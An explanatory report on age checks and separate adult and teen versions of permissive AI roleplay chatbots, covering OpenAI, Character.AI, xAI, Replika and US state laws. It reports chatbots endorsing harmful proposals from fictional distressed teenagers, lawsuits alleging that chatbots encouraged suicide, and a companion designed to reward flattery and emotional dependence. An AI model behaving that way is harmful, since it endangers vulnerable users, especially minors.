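# Can age checks and separate adult versions make permissive AI roleplay chatbots safe?

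## What are permissive roleplay chatbots, and why gate them by age?

A permissive roleplay chatbot is a program that plays a character and lets the scene turn sexual, violent or otherwise mature where a mainstream assistant would refuse. The character might be a detective, a vampire or an invented girlfriend, and its lines are written by a large language model (software that writes text by predicting what comes next). Some companies offer or have planned such chatbots for adults only, with a milder version for minors. Whether this protects anyone depends on how well a company can tell adults from minors, and on what each group encounters in its version.

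### How a roleplay product differs from an assistant

People mostly use a general assistant such as ChatGPT for one-off tasks. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* contrasts this with platforms such as Replika and Character.AI, where the conversation is meant to continue. Character.AI became the best known of these platforms. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded it in November 2021. It let people chat openly with a vast number of characters, most of them made by other users (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

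A character on such a platform keeps its name, history and way of speaking from one day to the next, and it usually remembers some of what the user has told it. Its tone is emotional, so it may greet a returning user with affection or reproach. People also stay longer, possibly because of these traits. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, cites findings that users of AI companions spend nearly four times as long with them as people do with chatbots like ChatGPT, and that about half of Replika's users report a romantic relationship with the avatar they created.

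For age limits, the most important feature of these chatbots is that nobody writes the content in advance. Suppose a user starts a chat with a character who captains a merchant ship in a fantasy world. The first messages are about a storm and a broken mast. The user's own character, a grown sailor, helps with the repairs, and the two shelter in the cabin. The user writes that the sailor takes the captain's hand. The model continues in the same mood and writes a kiss, and the user then asks what happens once the lamp goes out. Twenty minutes earlier, this was an adventure story suitable for a ten-year-old. A film censor can watch a whole film before a child does, but this scene doesn't exist until the user asks for it, and no single message marks the point where the story changed.

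Roleplay chatbots also overlap with general assistants, since a user can ask an assistant to play a part, and many teenagers treat assistants as friends.

### Checking age and splitting the product

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. There are four.

- Self-declaration: the user types a birth date or ticks a box. It costs almost nothing and stops only the honest.
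- Age verification: the company relies on a known date of birth, such as one on a passport or in an official record.
- Age estimation: software predicts age from physical traits, usually a photograph of the face.
- Age inference: the company deduces age from facts about the account, such as its history, its hours of activity or what the user talks about. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its version age prediction.

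Companies often combine age-check methods. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), OpenAI will probably predict users' ages and also ask for identification in some cases or countries. According to the same analysis, a tick-box age check is not enough.

Any of these methods can mistake a minor for an adult (a false acceptance) or an adult for a minor (a false rejection). A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. If a service has 1,000 minors and 9,000 adults, and its check errs one time in ten for each group, it lets 100 minors into the adult version and turns away 900 adults. The company can reduce the number of minors admitted by adding a buffer, a margin above the legal age. If everyone who looks under 25 must show a document, fewer 16-year-olds get in, but a great many 22-year-olds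 have to show one too.

Once a company has sorted its users, it can segment its product, which means running different versions or rules for different groups, here mainly minors and adults. Segmentation takes three common forms. The company may publish a separate app for younger users, as Google does with YouTube Kids. It may keep one app and add a mature mode that adults must unlock, as OpenAI planned for erotica in ChatGPT before shelving the idea. Or it may give everyone the ordinary version and tighten the rules when an account seems to belong to a minor.

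The choice of design determines how users of unknown age are treated. If adults must unlock the permissive mode, these users stay in the restricted version, and adults have to prove their age. If the adult rules are the default and tighten for suspected minors, these users get the adult rules until something suggests they are underage, so protection depends on how well the company guesses. A separate app may have no age check, in which case protection depends on a child or parent picking the right app.

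### Why minors come first

Most societies already keep minors away from pornography and gambling, on the view that children cannot consent to some things or judge their risks. Roleplay chatbots raise the same worry in a more personal form, because they respond to the user. Some experimental evidence suggests that companion chatbots handle vulnerable teenagers badly. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, researchers presented ten chatbots with six highly problematic proposals from fictional troubled teenagers. The two companion bots endorsed 58% of the proposals on average, compared with 25% for the eight bots in the role of therapist. Both companion bots also missed what a depressed girl meant by wanting to join them "in eternity". The study was a small pilot, and two companion bots are too few to represent the industry.

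It is uncertain how many minors use these products. The most familiar figure, 72% of American teenagers, comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns on child safety. The survey used a broad definition that included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, alongside products designed for the purpose, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, cited in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, thinks the number may be slightly inflated because some respondents probably had any chatbot in mind. About a third of the sample, 341 of 1,060, also came from a panel that was not randomly selected, according to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational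 Purposes*, though the pollsters weighted the results to match the population.

Estimates of use are lower when survey questions are narrower. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked about specific uses of chatbots and found far fewer teenagers using them for company or comfort. Two later American surveys included children as young as nine: Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from its Youth AI Safety Institute. The newest figures come from an international Gallup study that included young adults, which Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

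| Source | Respondents | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 in the US, aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" | 72% at least once; 52% a few times a month or more |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 in the US, aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Chatbots for casual conversation; for emotional support or advice | 16%; 12% |
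| Common Sense Media | 1,204 in the US, aged 9–17, March 2026 | AI for discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of those who use AI |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 in the US, aged 9–17, published October 2026 | Any AI chatbot or companion | 36% of 9-year-olds; 73% by age 13 |
| Gault, on Gallup | About 16,000 in 16 countries, aged 15–22, published November 2026 | AI as a companion | 33% |

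None of these headline numbers measures mature roleplay. The closest available figures come from the 2025 Common Sense survey, as summarized in CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. In that survey, 12% reported role-play and 8% reported romantic or flirtatious exchanges. Those shares are much smaller than 72%, but they still represent a great many children. Unsuitable material also reaches minors who weren't looking for it. In the March 2026 survey, 17% of the young chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not all right or not meant for their age, and only a third of that group had told a trusted adult.

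The surveys also link companion use to loneliness. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not determine which came first. A lonely teenager may turn to a chatbot, or long hours with a chatbot may leave less time for other people.

Two deaths, more than any survey, brought the matter before courts and legislatures. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long, intimate conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he had struggled with his mental health and had sexualized conversations with a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia alleged the chatbot encouraged him to take his own life. The parties agreed to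 settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, so no jury decided whether the product caused his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, took his own life in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against the company, and private plaintiffs filed five complaints the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

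The two cases involve different dangers. Setzer was using a roleplay product, and some of the conversation was sexual. Raine was using a general assistant that refused to write erotica for anyone, and his family's allegations concern suicide and emotional dependence. If they are right, a product can harm a teenager without producing any of the content that an age gate is meant to block.

### The case for a gate, and the case against

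The main objection to protecting minors by refusing mature roleplay to everyone is that adults are entitled to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the principle "treat adult users like adults" when he announced in October 2025 that the company planned to allow erotica. Much ordinary fiction deals with sex, cruelty and crime, and any adult can buy it in a bookshop. A chatbot that refuses all such material cannot help write a war novel or a bedroom scene, and it denies adults a form of sexual expression that involves no other person.

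A further, practical argument is that demand for sexual AI content remains when a large company refuses to provide it. The Next Web notes that some smaller, less scrutinized firms already serve this market. Their users may find weaker moderation and no help in a crisis, so a well-run product behind an age gate could be safer for adults. But the gate itself may drive people to those same firms if they dislike showing a passport or their face.

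One objection to gating is that it doesn't fix the underlying problem. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a group that sues chatbot companies, raised it after Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in late 2025. She told Bloomberg Law, in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, that the ban "doesn’t change any of the incentives to design these products differently", and that some adults are susceptible to the same manipulation. If she is right, a gate can even do harm by giving a company an excuse to leave the adult version unchanged.

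Others doubt that age gates work. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet more than a third of American 9-year-olds have used one. The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes from this that age gating does not appear to be working. This is good evidence against unenforced age limits, but it reveals little about whether passport checks would work.

Another objection is that companies must check adults' ages too in order to identify children. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that smaller firms may be tempted to sell the data they collect to advertisers. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) rejects both age checks for all users and restrictions on content. She would have parents set a "child flag" once on a child's device, which apps and websites with age-restricted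 material would have to obey. Adults would not have to prove their age, but the flag would not protect children whose parents never set it.

### Four tests of "safe"

These disputes are partly about facts and partly about what "safe" should mean. The word covers four separate tests, and an arrangement can pass one but fail another.

1. Minors stay out of the adult version. This depends on the rate of false acceptance, and on how many minors get round the check altogether.
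2. The restricted version is safe for the minors inside it. A perfect gate is of little use if the teen version fosters dependence or mishandles a suicidal child.
3. Adults who pass the gate do not come to serious harm. A birth date says nothing about whether someone is lonely, psychotic or in crisis.
4. The cost to everyone who faces the check is acceptable. It includes the loss of privacy, the risk of a data leak and the adults whom the check wrongly refuses.

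The first and last tests conflict, since the surest way to catch more 17-year-olds is to demand more proof of age from everyone. The other two depend mainly on how a company designs the product, so better age checks won't settle them.

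## What have chatbot companies tried so far?

OpenAI planned to offer erotica to verified adults and a milder ChatGPT to everyone else, but it never launched the adult version. Other companies have tried parts of this approach. Character.AI stopped minors from using open-ended chat, xAI offered a sexualized companion with little age checking, and Replika removed erotic roleplay for everyone, then restored it for its longest-standing users.

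### OpenAI's adult mode

Sam Altman announced on X on October 14, 2025, that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults from December, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* (2025). He said OpenAI had kept ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health but could now safely relax the rules in most cases. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues".

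The rules had been loosening for months. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. There was also evidence of demand. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, some users complained that they had lost friends and romantic partners. Almost 6,000 people signed a petition, and the company brought the old model back.

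If the age-prediction software was unsure about a user's age, they would get the under-18 version until they proved they were an adult. Critics doubted that this would work, and the entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that the plan would "backfire hard" because parents wouldn't trust the filter. Altman responded to the wider criticism by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

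OpenAI first delayed the launch in December, when Fidji Simo, its head of applications, moved it to the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* reports that OpenAI wanted to improve age prediction first. The company began rolling out its age prediction system on January 20, a step that Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) described as preparation for adult content.

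In the same month, OpenAI briefed its council on well-being and AI, a group of eight outside experts it had chosen. All eight opposed the plan, arguing that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way in. One, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting.

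OpenAI postponed the launch again in early March, this time without setting a new date. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* said that "getting the experience right will take more time" and that other work had priority. OpenAI had also narrowed the plan. ChatGPT would write explicit text but not produce explicit images, audio or video, and a spokesperson called this smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Leaving out images reduced the risk of fake nudes of real people but did little about the advisers' main worry, since people can become attached to a chatbot through text alone.

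On March 26, 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. The press accounts give four separate problems:

- Age prediction made too many mistakes. At one point it took about 12% of minors for adults.
- Users might become too attached. Besides the advisers' warning, staff raised the risks of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. One senior employee left over the issue, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.
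- The models wrote about illegal acts. After engineers trained them on sexual material, they also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that proved hard to filter out.
- The money wasn't worth it. Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation, as The Next Web reports.

A perfect age check would have solved only the first of these problems. The other three are about how the adult version would affect adults, what it would write and how much money it would make.

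It is harder to tell which of them decided the matter, because much of the detail comes from unnamed insiders. OpenAI said that it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, and that there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". This was a change from October, when Altman justified the plan by saying that the serious mental health problems were under control. But OpenAI was also cutting what it called "side quests" that week, including its video app Sora, so business priorities may have mattered as much as caution.

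The project had still not launched by early December 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports internal discussions about scrapping it altogether. In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica found that it still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

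### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI kept the age-prediction system and used it for a different purpose. On August 18, 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter rules and more help with studying. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company automatically enrolls anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. The rollout was global, with full availability in Australia due on September 8, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

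The check continues after sign-up. Suppose a 24-year-old gave her real birth date when she opened her account, but her topics and hours of use come to resemble a teenager's. OpenAI may move her to the teen version, email her and prompt her to verify her age. She can continue under the teen rules or verify her age through Persona, an outside identity-checking firm, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms she is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

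Not every adult placed in the under-18 version by mistake can verify their age to leave it. When OpenAI introduced age prediction in January, it promised in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that these adults would always have a fast, simple way to correct the error. Its current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, says that adults moved to the under-18 version by a new prediction can verify at any time, but others have to check their settings to see whether they have the option.

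A 16-year-old who typed a false birth date, and whose habits the software classifies as adult, gets no prompt and stays in the ordinary version. That matters less than it would have under adult mode, because ordinary ChatGPT doesn't offer erotica, but he still misses the protections OpenAI built for his age group.

Those protections cover how the chatbot talks as well as what it talks about. Since January, OpenAI had restricted sexual, romantic and violent roleplay for suspected minors, along with gore and dangerous viral challenges. Under the August version, ChatGPT also should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said it shouldn't call itself a friend either (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take a break, which stress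 that they are talking to an AI.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations. Many of the other features are for schoolwork. Study Mode responds to a question with guiding questions and steps, and families can set hours when it is on by default. If a teenager seems to want ChatGPT to do an assignment for them, a reminder encourages them to work through it.

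These limits on warmth address emotional dependence, which a filter for sexual content would miss. It is unclear whether the limits hold in practice. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and called it an unacceptable risk.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

In December 2024, after Megan Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI introduced a separate, milder model for under-18s. It went further on October 29, 2025, when it announced that minors would lose open-ended chat, the back-and-forth conversation with a character that was the platform's main attraction. It first limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit until the ban took effect on November 25, as Fortune (2025) reported.

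After the chat ban, minors could still use the site to make videos, stories and streams with the characters. They could also generate images within safety limits and reread their old chats, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Banning chat is simpler to enforce than a rule about content, because the company only has to know which accounts belong to minors and doesn't have to judge every scene as it unfolds.

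It was still difficult to tell whether an account belonged to an adult or a minor. At first Character.AI judged age partly by the kind of character a user chose to talk to, which is a weak clue because adults and teenagers may choose the same characters. The company later planned to use its own tool together with outside services such as Persona. TechBriefly (2025) reported that it might turn to facial recognition and government ID where these weren't enough. Most adults could therefore expect to pass without showing a document, but they would have to let software study how they used the site.

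Less than a year after the ban, on October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection to sell itself under court supervision. The evidence doesn't settle whether a roleplay company can survive without teenagers. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and didn't mention the ban. It had faced lawsuits before the ban. The service was still running at the time of the notice, and the company said it would wind the platform down if it received no workable bid.

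The sale also raised the question of what happens to intimate conversations when the company holding them goes bankrupt. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a coalition of 40 attorneys general intervened over who could buy the chats, and pointed out that 2.1 million American accounts belonged to people who had said they were under 18. The true number was probably higher, because that count leaves out children who gave a false age. The blogger Markus Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that by late November one bidder had offered $10 million for a package that included the app and the chat histories, on condition that the records could be transferred without asking users for permission again. Those records still included minors' conversations from before the ban.

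### xAI's companions and mature settings

While OpenAI hesitated, Elon Musk's company xAI added companions to its chatbot Grok in July 2025. The best known was Ani, an animated woman in the style of Japanese cartoons, whom Nolan describes as highly sexualized. The app kept a score of Ani's affection for the user, and she became more explicit as the score rose. This design rewards users for spending time with Ani and flattering her, so the advisers' fear of dependence applies even if every user is an adult.

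In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy" setting to Grok's image and video generator. When a reporter from The Verge tried the setting that month, the app asked her age once and did not require proof.

Users then made Grok produce fake sexual images of real people, including children, which drew condemnation around the world, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. In January 2026 xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Age checks protect users, but permissive products can also harm people who never use them. Even a strict passport check would not have prevented this abuse, because an adult with a valid passport can still make a fake nude of a neighbor.

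The affair hurt the case for adult chatbots elsewhere too. According to Engadget, it added to the unease among OpenAI's investors about adult mode.

### Replika's reversal

In an earlier case, Replika took erotic roleplay away from adults who already had it. Replika gives each user a single companion, which learns about them over months. By early 2023, many paying users had sexual or romantic relationships with their companions.

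In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, which makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. One of its complaints was that the app had no age check. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block those who said they were children.

At about the same time, Luka removed erotic roleplay for everyone. Companions that had been affectionate the day before now changed the subject or refused. Many users described the change as a bereavement, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. In March, the company let users switch back to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before February 1, 2023.

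Access to the permissive version therefore depended on when someone joined, which is a poor guide to age. A 15-year-old who had signed up in January could get the permissive version, while a 50-year-old who signed up in March got the restricted one. The rule makes more sense as a remedy for attachment, because it gave grieving users their companions back and avoided creating new relationships of the same kind.

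The protests over GPT-4o followed a similar course two years later. Both companies found it hard to withdraw a personality once people had grown fond of it. This is a reason to do the research before launch, as OpenAI now says it will, because a company that discovers harm afterwards may hurt some users again by fixing it.

### The smaller services

The market that smaller firms serve was growing before OpenAI announced its plan. ARK Invest, a firm that invests in new technology, estimated that AI platforms for adults had taken 14.5% of a market once dominated by OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, up from 1.5% a year earlier. The figure, which Nolan cites, covers adult AI platforms in general, so it is weak evidence about roleplay.

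A small roleplay service is cheap to start because its owner doesn't have to train a model from scratch. A small firm can download a model that its developer has released publicly, retrain it to stop refusing sexual or violent requests, and add a library of characters. Other services provide only the characters and the chat window, and users connect them to a model that runs elsewhere. Users with technical skills can also run everything on a home computer.

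These setups differ in where someone could check a user's age. A website with its own accounts can do it at sign-up. Where one firm supplies the chat window and another supplies the model, each may assume that the check is the other's job. When the model runs on a home computer, no company controls access to it, so the only possible checks are when someone downloads the model or by a parent who controls the computer.

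There is little evidence on how chatbot services check users' ages. In April 2025 Common Sense Media published tests of Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, another companion app, and warned that a teenager could get past their age limits with a false birth date. The tests took place before Character.AI's ban and covered only three of the better-known apps, so they can't show how common weak checks are across the market. Obscure services probably have less reason to check carefully, because they attract less attention from regulators and journalists. A subscription fee may keep out some younger children who have no bank card, but it won't stop a 16-year-old who has one.

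### The strategies side by side

The table includes OpenAI's adult mode as the company planned it.

| Strategy | Who faces a check | When | Method | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's adult mode (shelved March 2026) | Adults who want erotica | Before the mode unlocks | Age prediction, with proof of age if the system is unsure | Explicit text becomes available |
| ChatGPT for Teens (August 2026) | Users of personal accounts | At sign-up and during use | Stated age and age prediction; selfie or ID for adults who object | Suspected minors get the teen version |
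| Character.AI's ban (November 2025) | Users of the platform | During use | In-house tool and outside services; face or ID if needed | Minors lose open-ended chat |
| Grok's "spicy" setting (August 2025) | Users who open the setting | Once, in the test by The Verge | Stated age, without proof | Sexualized images and video become available |
| Replika's partial return (March 2023) | Existing users | When the old version returned | Date of joining, with no test of age | Earlier users can resume erotic roleplay |
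| Companion apps tested in April 2025 | New users | At sign-up | Stated birth date | The user can start chatting |

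## What do laws now require of companion chatbots?

Companies largely chose how to design their age gates and teen versions, under pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity, but state laws now dictate part of the design. By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). California and New York have since passed stricter ones. The laws differ most in what a company must know about a user's age before it must give that user the protections for minors.

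### Disclosure and crisis protocols: California's SB 243

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition doesn't depend on how a company markets its product, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general assistants too. The law exempts customer service bots. It also exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss sex, self-harm or mental health.

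Two of the duties protect users of every age. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it isn't one. The company also may not run the chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and from July 2027 companies must report the number of these referrals each year.

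Other duties apply only to a user the company "knows is a minor". The company must tell that user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" or directly telling the minor to engage in such conduct. A written love scene between the user's character and the chatbot's fits neither description easily, although such scenes are the main thing a permissive roleplay product adds.

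SB 243's added protections for minors also apply only if the company knows the user is a minor. If a 15-year-old types a false birth date and nothing else reveals her age, the company owes her only what it owes an adult. The law doesn't require companies to check ages, so a company that avoids learning them faces less legal risk than one that checks. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

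### Check every user's age or treat everyone as a child: SB 1119

On September 10, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, officially called Adam's Law. Companies no longer benefit from not knowing users' ages, because they must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for under-18s, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

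For apps, the company will mostly rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system passes on. A website may not receive that signal, in which case, as Eichen and Leong explain, the company must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor", a standard from California's 2024 social media law. Under the state attorney general's draft rules, companies could use facial age estimation, government ID or cryptographic methods that confirm a user is an adult without revealing anything else, but they could not rely on a typed birth date. The final rules are due by the end of 2026.

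By default, a minor's chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and the child can use it for no more than an hour at a sitting and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A 16-year-old may reopen an old chat, provided the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or asking for gifts to keep the relationship going. The rule on romance applies to text, which SB 243 largely left out.

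If a company chooses not to check ages, SB 1119 applies these rules to adults too, and the time limits stay in place until the company has actual knowledge that a user is not a child. A romantic companion app could hardly operate on those terms, so SB 1119 in effect requires permissive roleplay products to check ages.

SB 1119 requires much less of companies that keep minors out. They must check ages and publish a description of how they do so, but they are exempt from most of the other duties. A company that admits minors must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, publish a child safety policy and pay for independent audits, the first by January 2029. Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue don't need audits until 2032, a delay that probably covers most small roleplay services. The cheapest way to comply may therefore be to ban minors, as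 Character.AI did for open-ended chat. The law adds almost no requirements for how the adult version should behave.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, though a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027 and deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, but its own list of protections does not start until July 1. As the two texts are worded, neither law will require break reminders for minors during those six months. The suicide protocol continues to apply to everyone.

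### Features for proven adults only: New York's S9051

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A company may provide them to a user in New York only if it doesn't know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that they aren't one. Without the second condition, a company could avoid the restriction by not asking users' ages.

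The law covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing, adaptive conversation, with exceptions for tools that can't leave a narrow purpose such as customer service. That makes it broader than California's laws. Several of the twelve features are plainly dangerous, such as promoting suicide or eating disorders, producing sexually explicit material, and encouraging a user to keep conversations secret. Others are part of the ordinary manner of a companion or even an assistant:

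- flattering the user;
- presenting something as the chatbot's personal opinion, even if the user asked for it;
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- raising the user's emotions without being asked;
- using personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

The first item in the statute has the widest effect on roleplay. It covers any output suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character that is human, alive" or has human emotions. Read literally, this stops a chatbot from playing a ship's captain for a 15-year-old, even in a harmless adventure story. A company could still offer New York teenagers a chatbot, but it could do little roleplay.

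Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, a company must use a "reasonable age assurance method" that guards against circumvention. It can accept a user's own word only when the user claims to be a minor. It must offer at least two methods, including one that either works without government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires keeping it.

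Only New York's attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The chatbot could also be shut down, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

Once a company has properly established that a user is an adult, S9051 no longer restricts any of the twelve features, so it doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering a lonely 40-year-old or urging him to keep their conversations secret. New York's earlier companion law, in force since November 2025, still gives adults some protection by requiring disclosure and a crisis protocol.

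| Law | In force | Who gets a minor's protections | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | Private suits for actual losses or $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | January 2027; most duties from July | Users found to be minors, or everyone if the company doesn't determine age | Up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; private suits for actual harm |
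| New York S9051 | January 2027 | Everyone, until an approved check indicates that the user is an adult | Up to $25,000 per violation; no private suits |

### The other states

When Tobey and colleagues counted companion chatbot laws, those in California, New York and Hawaii were already in effect. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. SB 1119 and S9051 came later, but both are from states already counted.

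All twelve states require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. By September, all but Rhode Island and New York also had extra protections for minors, and New York has since added its own. These protections usually require parental controls and reasonable measures to block sexual content and emotional manipulation.

In most states, the extra protections apply when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. The "reason to know" standard is stricter than SB 243's, but it doesn't require companies to look for signs that a user is a minor. A company with records of a user discussing her eighth-grade homework every evening would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know she was a minor, even if she had entered an adult's birth date.

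Colorado and Georgia require companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia requires this only where the check is proportionate to the risk that a user could reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A filter that usually works might not satisfy that test, because the chatbot would still be capable of those interactions when the filter failed.

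State laws also differ in which products they cover. Most cover chatbots that have human traits and sustain a relationship. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which could include an ordinary assistant.

A few provisions apply directly to adults. Washington requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human, which could bar a roleplay character from insisting that he is a man. Oregon requires further intervention, following clinical best practice, when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

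### Congress and existing law

By the fall of 2026, Congress had several chatbot bills before it but had not agreed on one. The best known is the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Its title describes it as a bill to require age verification by AI chatbots, and it would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, it would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly give minors access to chatbots that simulate sexually explicit conduct or encourage suicide or violence.

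The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), an announcement from his office. It went on the Senate's calendar on May 11, but the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor recorded no floor vote after that.

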